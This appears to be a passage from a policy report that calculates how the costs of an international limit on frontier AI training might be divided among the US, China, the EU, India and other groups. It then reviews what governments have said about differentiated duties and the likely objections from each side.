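At equal weights, the AI index would assign the United States about 55 percent of the cost of AI limits, China 13 percent and the European Union 10 percent. India and the Gulf states would owe about 2 percent each, and the least developed countries together about 0.1 percent. These shares are rough calculations made for this report, not published estimates. They depend most on the weight negotiators give to responsibility, because the United States has about a fifth of the world's capacity but nine tenths of its frontier training compute.

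### Inputs

The calculation divides the world into eight groups. The Gulf states are Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Oman and Bahrain. "Other rich states" include Japan, Britain, South Korea and Canada, and "all others" include Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Russia.

| | Population (millions) | Average income | Gini | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 340 | $75,000 | 0.40 | 89.6% |
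| China | 1,410 | $24,000 | 0.45 | 6.9% |
| European Union | 450 | $54,000 | 0.35 | 2.6% |
| India | 1,450 | $10,000 | 0.45 | 0% |
| Gulf states | 60 | $60,000 | 0.45 | 0.9% |
| Least developed countries | 1,200 | $3,500 | 0.45 | 0% |
| Other rich states | 400 | $50,000 | 0.35 | 0% |
| All others | 2,800 | $15,500 | 0.50 | 0% |

The inputs have the following sources and dates:

- **Population, income and Gini:** round working figures for about 2024, not official statistics. Income means gross domestic product (GDP) per person in 2021 international dollars.
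- **Development threshold:** $10,400 a year in 2021 international dollars, which is the $7,500 of Baer and colleagues updated for US inflation.
- **Training compute:** Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, with each model assigned to its developer's country. The count leaves out GPT-4, which predates the Bletchley Declaration.

The European figure consists of two models from the French company Mistral, and the Gulf figure consists of one Saudi model. The Gini for "all others" is the highest because incomes differ between the group's members as well as within them.

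### Shares at equal weights

The lognormal formula estimates capacity from population, income and the Gini coefficient. By this estimate, 98.9 percent of people in the United States are above the threshold, and capacity averages $64,600 per inhabitant, or $22.0 trillion in total. In China, 71 percent are above the threshold, and capacity averages $14,700 per inhabitant, or $20.7 trillion in total.

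The AI index in the last column is the average of the two columns before it.

| | People above threshold (millions) | Capacity (trillions) | Capacity share | Responsibility share | AI index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 336 | $22.0 | 20.5% | 89.6% | 55.0% |
| China | 1,007 | $20.7 | 19.3% | 6.9% | 13.1% |
| European Union | 444 | $19.6 | 18.3% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| India | 463 | $4.6 | 4.2% | 0% | 2.1% |
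| Gulf states | 57 | $3.0 | 2.8% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Least developed countries | 52 | $0.3 | 0.3% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Other rich states | 393 | $15.9 | 14.8% | 0% | 7.4% |
| All others | 1,335 | $21.5 | 20.0% | 0% | 10.0% |

China's capacity now nearly equals America's. In the 2010 projection it was a fifth as large, and more than three quarters of Chinese people were below the threshold. Baer and colleagues expected a change of this kind, projecting that China's share of the climate burden would rise from 5.5 to 15.2 percent between 2010 and 2030 while America's fell from 33.1 to 25.5 percent.

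The income figures are only approximate, so it helps to repeat the calculation with published capacity shares, even old ones. Combining the 2010 shares with the same training compute gives the United States 60 percent, the European Union 16 percent and China 6 percent. Compared with an agreement based on the income figures, one that used the 2010 shares would halve China's obligation and raise the European Union's by half.

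Venture capital data provide a check on the responsibility column. *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag 2025), a note for the US Federal Reserve, lists venture capital investment in generative AI start-ups in six economies from 2012 to 2024. The United States received $36.4 billion, China $2.8 billion, the European Union $2.1 billion, and Britain, Canada and Japan a combined $1.2 billion. The American share is 86 percent, the Chinese 7 percent and the European Union's 5 percent, close to their shares of training compute. Using these investment shares in the responsibility column would lower the American index from 55 to 53 percent.

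The agreement between money and compute is encouraging but incomplete, because venture capital figures leave out Chinese public money and what Google and Meta spend from their own profits. Local government funds put roughly $184 billion into nearly 10,000 AI-related firms in China over a decade, according to research that Haag cites. Most of those firms probably do not develop frontier models, but even a small part of the money would exceed the $2.8 billion of private capital.

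### How much the weight matters

In the climate index, the weight on responsibility had little effect on the largest payers' overall shares, because their shares of capacity and responsibility were similar. The next table compares capacity and responsibility in the 2010 climate projection with the same terms in the AI index. The gap is how many percentage points a country's overall share changes as the weight on responsibility rises from 0 to 1.

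| | Climate: capacity / responsibility | Gap | AI: capacity / responsibility | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 29.7% / 36.4% | +6.7 | 20.5% / 89.6% | +69.1 |
| China | 5.8% / 5.2% | −0.6 | 19.3% / 6.9% | −12.4 |
| European Union | 28.8% / 22.6% | −6.2 | 18.3% / 2.6% | −15.7 |
| India | 0.7% / 0.3% | −0.4 | 4.2% / 0% | −4.2 |

The weight therefore affects the American share about ten times as much in the AI index as in the climate index. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 would add almost 7 percentage points to that share in the AI index and less than 1 point in the climate index. The United States would pay half of the cost at a weight of about 0.43 in the AI index.

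This result does not depend on the rough income figures. With the 2010 capacity shares, the American gap would still be 60 points. Measuring responsibility by where chips are installed would give the United States a 72 percent share and a gap of about 52 points.

Every group except the United States would have its smallest share at a weight of 1. American negotiators would want a weight of 0, which would cut their country's share to a fifth and give China a share almost as large. Baer and colleagues could choose equal weights for the climate index without much dispute, because moving the weight by a tenth changed every large country's share by less than 1 point. For AI, choosing the weight would probably be the hardest part of the negotiation.

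### Exchange rates and the threshold

The main version adds up capacity in international dollars. The test below converts it to US dollars at market exchange rates, assuming that one international dollar of income is worth 75 US cents in other rich states, 70 cents in the European Union, 50 cents in China and the Gulf, 40 cents in "all others", 30 cents in the least developed countries and 25 cents in India. These are also round working figures for about 2024.

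One further test removes the threshold, so that all income counts as capacity, and another doubles it to $20,800. All rows weight capacity and responsibility equally, except the capacity-only and responsibility-only rows. "Everyone else" combines other rich states with all remaining states.

| Version | US | China | EU | India | Gulf | Least developed | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
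| Main version | 55.0% | 13.1% | 10.4% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.1% | 17.4% |
| Capacity only | 20.5% | 19.3% | 18.3% | 4.2% | 2.8% | 0.3% | 34.7% |
| Responsibility only | 89.6% | 6.9% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Market exchange rates | 60.7% | 10.9% | 11.2% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 14.8% |
| No threshold | 52.3% | 13.4% | 8.5% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 18.7% |
| Doubled threshold | 57.2% | 12.0% | 11.5% | 1.2% | 2.1% | under 0.1% | 16.0% |

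Using market exchange rates cuts India's share by more than half but China's by only about a sixth. It raises the American share by nearly 6 percentage points because measured American income stays the same while almost every other country's falls.

Removing the threshold barely changes China's share, because China's share of world income is close to its share of income above the threshold. It doubles India's share and raises the least developed countries' share about tenfold. Those countries would still owe only 1.2 percent of the total, so the change would save rich states little money. Doubling the threshold would protect people on up to $57 a day and raise the United States' share by about 2 percentage points.

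### Whose chips count

The main version assigns each training run to the developer's country. The other two rules assign runs by where they took place or by who owned the chips, but no published list gives this information for every run. A test of those rules therefore has to count installed chips instead of training runs, which changes what is counted as well as the rule.

The host rule uses Epoch AI's shares of chips installed since 2022. The owner rule uses Epoch AI's finding that five American companies hold 71 percent of the world's compute and its estimate that Chinese companies hold just over 5 percent. Smaller American firms own an unknown part of the remaining 24 percent, so the American total is between 71 and 95 percent.

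| Rule | US share of compute | US index | China's share of compute | China's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's country (training compute) | 90% | 55% | 7% | 13% |
| Host country (installed chips) | 72% | 46% | 10% | 15% |
| Owner's country (installed chips) | 71–95% | 46–58% | 5% | 12% |

The host rule would save the United States about $9 billion of every $100 billion. China's share would be about 2 percentage points higher under the host rule than under the developer rule, and about 1 point lower under the owner rule.

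China's figure under the owner rule is low partly because the ownership data exclude smuggled chips. Google owns roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world total, which implies about 20 million worldwide and a little over 1 million for China. Adding Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips, 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, would raise China's share of compute to between 7 and 13 percent and its index to between 13 and 16 percent. The world total would stay the same because the sales data already count those chips under other owners.

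China's share also depends on the unit of measurement. *Compute Forecast*, from the European AI policy scenario project Europe 2031, estimates that China has about 5 percent of world compute in H100-equivalents but 11.5 percent in gigawatts, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. Switching to gigawatts would add about $3 billion to China's part of a $100 billion bill, though its computing power would be the same. Treaty negotiators should therefore measure computing power rather than electricity.

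Europe has about 5 percent of the world's AI compute, according to the same forecast. Under a host rule, this would raise the European Union's index from 10 to about 12 percent. In the forecast's more ambitious scenario, Europe's share grows to 15 percent by 2031. If all of that compute were in the European Union and the EU's capacity share stayed the same, the EU would pay $5 billion more of every $100 billion than with a 5 percent share, even if American companies used most of the new machines.

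The Gulf states have the most to lose from a host rule. No published figure gives their present share of compute, but their announced sites give some idea of their future share. Europe 2031 lists 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia, and projects a world total of about 370 gigawatts in 2031. If all these sites are built on time, the Gulf would host 2.3 percent of world compute, and its index would rise from 1.8 to 2.5 percent. India's 5 announced gigawatts would raise its index from 2.1 to 2.8 percent.

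Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the largest Gulf site, a planned campus in Abu Dhabi, would have the computing power of 20 million H100 chips around 2030, as much as the whole world had at the end of 2025.

The host shares can also change quickly. Epoch AI reports 2.5-fold annual growth in newly sold chips. At that rate, the latest year's chips make up 60 percent of the cumulative total, so an agreement that used a host rule would have to update its shares every year.

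### What each country would prefer

The weight given to responsibility changes every group's share more than any other choice does, except for the least developed countries, whose share depends most on whether there is a threshold. If negotiators settled on equal weights, governments would turn to the remaining choices.

| | Lowest share at equal weights | Choice that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 46% | Installed chips by host country, or by owner if American firms hold only 71% |
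| China | 10.9% | Market exchange rates |
| European Union | 8.5% | No threshold |
| India | 0.8% | Market exchange rates |
| Gulf states | 1.5% | No threshold or market exchange rates |
| Least developed countries | under 0.1% | Doubled threshold or market exchange rates |

China and India would both benefit from market exchange rates, and India would also benefit from a higher threshold. The European Union would save money by opposing both, but its governments would be embarrassed to argue against any exemption for the poor. They could save more by supporting a greater weight on responsibility, which would put them on the same side as China.

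### How precise the shares are

At equal weights, the United States has the largest share in every version, between 46 and 61 percent. That range is more trustworthy than the 55 percent in the main table. China's share is between about 11 and 17 percent. The upper figure uses Haag's estimate that China has 14 percent of the world's high-end AI compute and the United States has 74 percent. Haag warns that the data cover only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity and that the figures for China are unreliable.

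These ranges do not cover every possible error in the income figures. If China's average income were 20 percent lower than assumed, its index would fall from 13.1 to 10.7 percent. Lowering China's Gini coefficient from 0.45 to 0.35 would reduce its index by less than half a percentage point, because most Chinese incomes are above the threshold. India's results are more sensitive to the Gini coefficient, but its share stays below 5 percent in every version.

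One undisclosed model could distort the estimate far more. Adding a Chinese training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to Epoch AI's list would raise China's index to 27 percent and lower America's to 42 percent. Nothing suggests that such a run took place before the list ended. Most of the large models known to be missing are American, and adding one of the same size from an American company would raise America's index to 57 percent.

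The number of people above the threshold is the least reliable result. The formula places about 4.1 billion people, half the world's population, above $28.50 a day. World Bank surveys found 3.8 billion people below $8.30 a day in 2022, so they would almost certainly show far fewer than 4.1 billion above $28.50. The formula probably overstates the number of people above the threshold in India, China and poorer states because it spreads all of GDP across individuals. The real average bill for each person above the threshold there would therefore be higher than the one calculated here.

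For the least developed countries, the estimates are meaningful only to an order of magnitude. Their share is well below 1 percent if the agreement keeps a development threshold, and about 1 percent if it does not.

### The bill for each $100 billion

The next table shows how each $100 billion a year, about 0.1 percent of world income, would be divided. For the illustrative programme of $20 billion, every amount would be a fifth as large. The amounts per person are averages over people above the threshold.

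| | Bill, main version | Per person | Bill, market exchange rates | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $55bn | $164 | $61bn | $180 |
| China | $13bn | $13 | $11bn | $11 |
| European Union | $10bn | $23 | $11bn | $25 |
| India | $2.1bn | $5 | $0.8bn | $2 |
| Gulf states | $1.8bn | $32 | $1.5bn | $27 |
| Least developed countries | $0.1bn | $2 | $0.1bn | $1 |
| Other rich states | $7.4bn | $19 | $8.6bn | $22 |
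| All others | $10bn | $7 | $6.2bn | $5 |

The average American above the threshold would owe about 13 times as much as the average Chinese person above it, compared with five to six times in the first climate figures. Most of this difference comes from responsibility. Of America's $55 billion, about $45 billion is for frontier compute and $10 billion is for capacity.

If the government recovered the $45 billion from AI developers, other Americans would owe an average of about $30 each, compared with $21 in the European Union and $10 in China. The levy would be heavy but not impossible for the industry to pay. It equals about 6 percent of the $764 billion that Goldman Sachs projected the largest American cloud companies would invest in 2026, though some frontier developers are much smaller.

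The world owes $50 billion for capacity, or about 47 cents for each $1,000 of income above the threshold. An American with an income of $50,000 would therefore pay about $18, and an Indian with $12,000 about 74 cents. Both would pay 47 US cents per 1,000 international dollars above the threshold, but in India that much income is worth only about $250 at market exchange rates. The Indian would therefore pay nearly 0.2 percent of income above the threshold, four times the American rate.

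Using market exchange rates removes this inequality, because each person would pay about 0.07 percent of their income above the threshold, wherever they lived. The columns with market rates are therefore the better guide to an actual bill.

### The shares applied to a compute cut

The same index gives a very different result when used to divide a cut in frontier compute instead of a bill. The table assumes a global cut of 40 percent from a baseline of 100 units. Each group's baseline is its training compute, and its part of the cut is its share in the main version.

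| | Baseline compute | Cut owed | Allowance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 89.6 | 22.0 | 67.6 |
| China | 6.9 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| European Union | 2.6 | 4.2 | −1.6 |
| India | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Gulf states | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Least developed countries | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Everyone else | 0 | 7.0 | −7.0 |
| World | 100 | 40 | 60 |

The United States would have an allowance of 67.6 units, more than the global limit of 60, because some other countries would have to cut more compute than they have, making their allowances negative. Together, those countries would have to buy 9.5 units, nearly all from the United States. Japan and India would have to pay American companies to do less frontier training. China would lose three quarters of its compute, and the United States only a quarter.

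Giving responsibility more weight would soften this result but could not reverse it. When training compute measures both responsibility and the baseline, any weight below 1 also counts America's much smaller share of capacity, so the American share of the cut stays below the American share of compute. At a weight of 1, every country would cut its own compute by 40 percent, regardless of its ability to pay.

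## What governments have said about unequal duties on AI

Governments could not agree on the AI index today because neither the United States nor China has accepted an international limit whose burden the index could divide. Poorer states have asked for money, access to AI and a say in governing it. The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, has made the clearest call for duties that differ between countries, but it gives no formula for setting them.

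### The United States

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House said America was in a race for "global dominance" in AI, as quoted in the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). In November 2026, around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, President Trump still opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his administration's name for AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called the technology "almost completely good" but added that people had to watch it.

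At home, the Trump administration has accepted AI controls that bind no government. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary agreement of September 2026 between Trump and six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The agreement creates no shared obligation to divide among countries, because it is between one government and its domestic companies.

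Talks with China have gone a little further. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced the dialogue in September and promised a meeting by November. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

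Ten days later, Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to establish "joint guardrails", although in September he had been reluctant to add any. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. They could eventually include a ceiling on training, or they could be only a telephone line between the two governments.

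At the same press conference, Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. If he enforced this, more of their new chips would stay in the United States, so a rule that assigns compute to the host country would give the United States a larger share of the obligation. American negotiators would then have less reason to prefer that rule.

### China

Chinese officials describe their country as both a leading AI power and a developing country. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson said in May that China and the United States needed to work together as leading AI powers. In trade, China claims developing-country status at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members give developing countries "special and differential treatment", such as longer deadlines for adopting rules. In September 2025, Premier Li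 Qiang announced that China would not seek new special treatment in current or future negotiations, but China kept its developing-country status.

That compromise could help with the index, which has no list of developed countries, so China could pay without giving up the developing-country status that matters to it diplomatically. But forgoing new privileges in trade talks is a much smaller step than accepting an annual bill.

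China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. The World Internet Conference groups the plan with two other Chinese documents that balance development with safety and cover technical supervision, support for industry and international cooperation. China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. These proposals favour common institutions and help for other countries. They are compatible with the index but do not commit China to any particular share of the cost.

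China already offers some help directly. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). A government gets diplomatic credit when it chooses its own partners and projects, and it would get less for paying an assessed share into a common fund. Negotiators could deduct aid from China's bill on the same terms as safety research, so that China couldn't count every sale of a subsidised AI system as a contribution.

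### A call for differentiated duties

In its November 2025 paper, the World Internet Conference complains that developing countries bear heavy compliance burdens but have little influence on decisions. It recommends sharing responsibility according to each country's "development level, technological capacity, and governance foundation". It cites the climate treaty's common but differentiated responsibilities and the WTO's special treatment for developing countries as precedents.

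The paper is not a statement of Chinese government policy. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led it with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Contributors include staff from Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies, and experts from Brazil, Sri Lanka and Europe. The paper's three criteria only partly match the terms of the Greenhouse Development Rights (GDR) framework.

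| World Internet Conference criterion | Nearest GDR term | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Development level | Capacity, with the development threshold | The criterion applies to countries, while GDR counts the incomes of individuals |
| Technological capacity | None | Ability to build or control AI is different from ability to pay |
| Governance foundation | None | A country with better regulators could owe more |
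| None | Responsibility | No criterion counts past contribution to the risk |

The lack of a responsibility term is surprising because the proposal cites the climate principle, which assigns duties partly by how much each country has contributed to the problem. The conference does call for leading developers to take responsibility for assessing and governing frontier models. But this duty is based on present control, so a developer could escape it by stopping frontier work.

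The conference does not explain how to measure or weight the three criteria. The next table is a new calculation based on one possible reading. Development level is a country's share of world income above the threshold, and technological capacity is its share of frontier training compute. For governance foundation, the table again multiplies population by the International Monetary Fund's average readiness scores: 0.68 for the United States, the European Union and other rich states, 0.32 for the least developed countries, and 0.46 for everyone else. These scores cover more than regulation, so they only roughly measure governance foundation.

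| | Development level | Technological capacity | Governance foundation | Average of the three | AI index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20.5% | 89.6% | 6.0% | 38.7% | 55.0% |
| China | 19.3% | 6.9% | 17.0% | 14.4% | 13.1% |
| European Union | 18.3% | 2.6% | 8.0% | 9.6% | 10.4% |
| India | 4.2% | 0% | 17.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% |
| Least developed countries | 0.3% | 0% | 10.0% | 3.4% | 0.1% |

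Under this reading, the criteria would more than triple India's share and raise the least developed countries' share from about 0.1 to 3.4 percent, while the United States' share would fall by 16 percentage points. The conference surely does not want that result. The governance column causes it, for the same reason that the readiness score failed as a measure of capacity. Without that column, the average would equal the AI index, since the index also uses training compute to measure responsibility.

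Governance foundation would do less harm if it were used to set deadlines. For example, a state without trained inspectors could get five years to set up a reporting system, while a state with an established regulator could get one. This is closer to the WTO's practice and would not change how much any state pays.

### What poorer states want

The main recent statement of developing countries' priorities came from the India-AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first global AI summit held in the Global South. By March, 92 countries had signed its declaration, according to *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact*, a May 2026 policy brief from the South Centre. The declaration's seven themes include wider access to AI resources, secure and trusted AI, and training for workers. Countries at very different levels of development signed it, so it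 is better evidence of what many governments would accept than of what the poorest ones would demand.

At New Delhi, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. He had already included the fund in a 2025 report on voluntary financing for AI capacity. The sum is small for this purpose. At 2025 prices, it would buy about 96,000 H100 chips, leaving nothing for electricity or staff.

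Contributions would be voluntary, so donors could use the index without a treaty, as campaigners already use the climate version to judge national pledges. The right version of the index depends on the fund's purpose. General development aid has little to do with who created AI risk, so capacity alone would be the fairer basis. Using the shares estimated earlier, the United States would then give $615 million, China $579 million and the European Union $549 million. If the fund instead compensated poorer countries for access they had lost because of AI limits, responsibility would count too. The United States would then give $1.65 billion and China about $390 million.

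The World Internet Conference suggests further sources of money, including development funds at the World Bank and regional banks, AI bonds, private investment in computing centres, and debt relief for countries that meet agreed targets. Debt relief and grants transfer money to poorer states, but bonds may not, because a country that repays the bonds itself has paid for its own computing centre.

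Guterres's 2025 report describes the aim for access as a "minimum irreducible AI capacity across skills, compute, data and models". This goes further than the access floor discussed earlier, which would let a clinic use an existing model. It would also give countries some means of building their own models, in line with calls at New Delhi to treat developing countries' innovators as co-creators of AI. They could still do this under a training ceiling if the models were small enough.

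Cost is a large part of the problem. The World Internet Conference reports that AI chips often cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much as they cost developed countries, relative to income per person. Africa has less than 1 percent of the world's most powerful supercomputers.

The US government offers other countries access to AI through exports. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) describes a programme to promote complete American AI systems abroad. This programme is hard to reconcile with Trump's more recent plan to stop American companies from building data centres overseas. A poor country could perhaps buy the chips and software, but it would have to find someone else to build and run the data centre, and might well turn to a Chinese company.

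Only 7 of the UN's 193 members had joined all of seven recent AI governance initiatives, and 118 had joined none, according to UN figures that the World Internet Conference cites. Two newer UN bodies, an international scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, are open to more countries. The General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The Global Dialogue gives governments and others a place to discuss cooperation and share good practice.

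Poorer states could use the Dialogue to debate an index but not to impose one, because its mandate covers only discussion. The World Internet Conference would go further and hold hearings on major AI governance decisions, where many countries could review how others had made the rules. Hearings would help a country that objected to its Gini coefficient or to the compute assigned to its companies, though much less if the United States and China had already settled the rules between themselves.

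Poorer states have asked for exemption less clearly than for money and access. The closest example in these documents is the World Internet Conference's complaint about compliance burdens, which concerns the cost of following rules rather than permission to train dangerous models. The development threshold would exempt poor people from the bill, but it wouldn't cover the cost of writing laws and hiring inspectors at home, which the common fund would have to pay separately. The New Delhi signatories also want international cooperation to respect national sovereignty, and a government could invoke that principle to keep inspectors out.

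### The American objection

An American president would have to explain why the country should take on more than half the burden of an agreement that threatens its lead. A halt would threaten that lead even if China stopped at the same time, because other countries could keep training models up to the ceiling while American companies could not move beyond it. No change to the index would prevent this loss. To accept the agreement, the United States would have to conclude that the danger was worse than losing some of its advantage.

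Negotiators could make it easier for countries to accept their shares by following the precedent of the UN's regular budget, which sets contributions mainly by national income and limits any member to 22 percent. The United States pays that maximum and China's share for 2025 to 2027 is about 20 percent, so both countries already belong to a system that divides costs by formula.

Applying the same limit to the AI index, however, would cause a new dispute. If the American share were capped at 22 percent and the other countries covered the rest in proportion to their present shares, China's share would rise from 13.1 to 22.7 percent, more than America's. A limit of 45 percent would be more realistic and would put China's share at 16 percent. Negotiators could instead lower the weight on responsibility from 0.5 to about 0.35. The American share would again be about 45 percent, but China's would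 be only 15 percent, so Beijing would probably find this concession easier to accept.

The word "index" may be a problem for a president who opposes "globalist regulation". The American government could more easily defend a fixed payment in a contract with China, backed by inspections in both countries, than a percentage that an international body recalculates every year.

### The Chinese objection

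For China, its share of the costs is a smaller problem than the possibility of permanently remaining behind the United States. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage risks together while the United States keeps its technological advantage, according to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The same article makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons. China considers three-way negotiations neither fair nor realistic at this stage because its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

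The parallel holds only in part. A ceiling well below the largest American and Chinese training runs would force the United States to give up more. The ceiling in the MIRI draft is 10²⁴ FLOP. On Epoch AI's list, the largest American run is about 460 times that ceiling, and the largest Chinese run is about 36 times. But the ceiling would also preserve the American lead in existing models, so China would have good reason to object.

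A discount on the index would not solve this. At equal weights, China would owe about $2.6 billion of the illustrative $20 billion a year, and cutting that to $1 billion would still leave its companies behind. China would gain more from access to chips for permitted work under inspection. But Trump wants to sell it only older chips and has said he would accept selling it none. As long as that is American policy, he would have to offer China another benefit, or both governments would have to be frightened enough to accept unequal positions.

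China might also object that its bill would keep rising as more of its people crossed the threshold. Fixing the shares for five years at a time would make the payments predictable, but a richer China would still pay more, a principle Beijing already accepts in the UN budget.

### The poorer states' objection

Developing countries could object that rich states would get binding limits at once, while the promised money arrived late or not at all. Their experience with climate finance makes this the most persuasive of the three complaints. The AI index would reduce what developing countries owe, but it could not make richer governments pay their shares.

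Phasing in duties could protect poor states. Their costly obligations, such as setting up an inspection agency, could start only after the fund had paid for the first year's staff and equipment. The ceiling on dangerous training would apply from the first day, but it would have little effect on a country with no frontier developers. The fund could also waive the least developed countries' tiny contributions, because the resentment they caused would outweigh the money they raised.

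India's position is harder to accommodate. It has no developer on the list of frontier models, but it would still owe about 2 percent of the bill because of its capacity. Indian officials might ask why they should pay anything for a danger that others created. But if the index excused every group with no listed frontier compute, it would excuse India, Japan and Britain, and shift nearly 20 percent of the total to the remaining countries. India has a better case for having its share calculated at market exchange rates, which would reduce it to 0.8 percent, and for a seat on the body that spends the money.

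### Two states have to consent

American and Chinese developers account for about 96 percent of the training compute on Epoch AI's list. If either country refused a limit, its companies could continue most of the work the limit was meant to stop. Even if almost every other state joined, the limit would not be effective, so a majority at the UN cannot replace American and Chinese consent.

The two governments would not need the full index for a first agreement. If they alone paid, their shares could be worked out from the same inputs:

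| Basis for the bill | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity only | 52% | 48% |
| Equal weights | 81% | 19% |
| Responsibility only | 93% | 7% |

If the index counted only capacity, the United States and China would split the cost almost equally. An even split is also the easiest result for both governments to defend at home, because neither would have to admit responsibility for AI risk. It would favor the United States, whose companies have done much more frontier training. China might accept that in return for equal authority over inspections, and other countries could come under the full index when they joined.

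Current talks are still far from such an agreement. The experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for reporting incidents, not comprehensive AI governance. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that each country would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations allowed. He argued that China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

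Even what the leaders agree on can be hard to verify. Bessent reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA found no mention of this in the written statements released after the talks. A treaty that divided billions of dollars would need written terms.

American policy could still change. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and voters from both parties opposed unrestricted data-centre growth in the 2026 midterm elections. But opposing a noisy data centre nearby does not imply support for a treaty with China. The Straits Times expected Trump and Xi to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could begin to define their guardrails.
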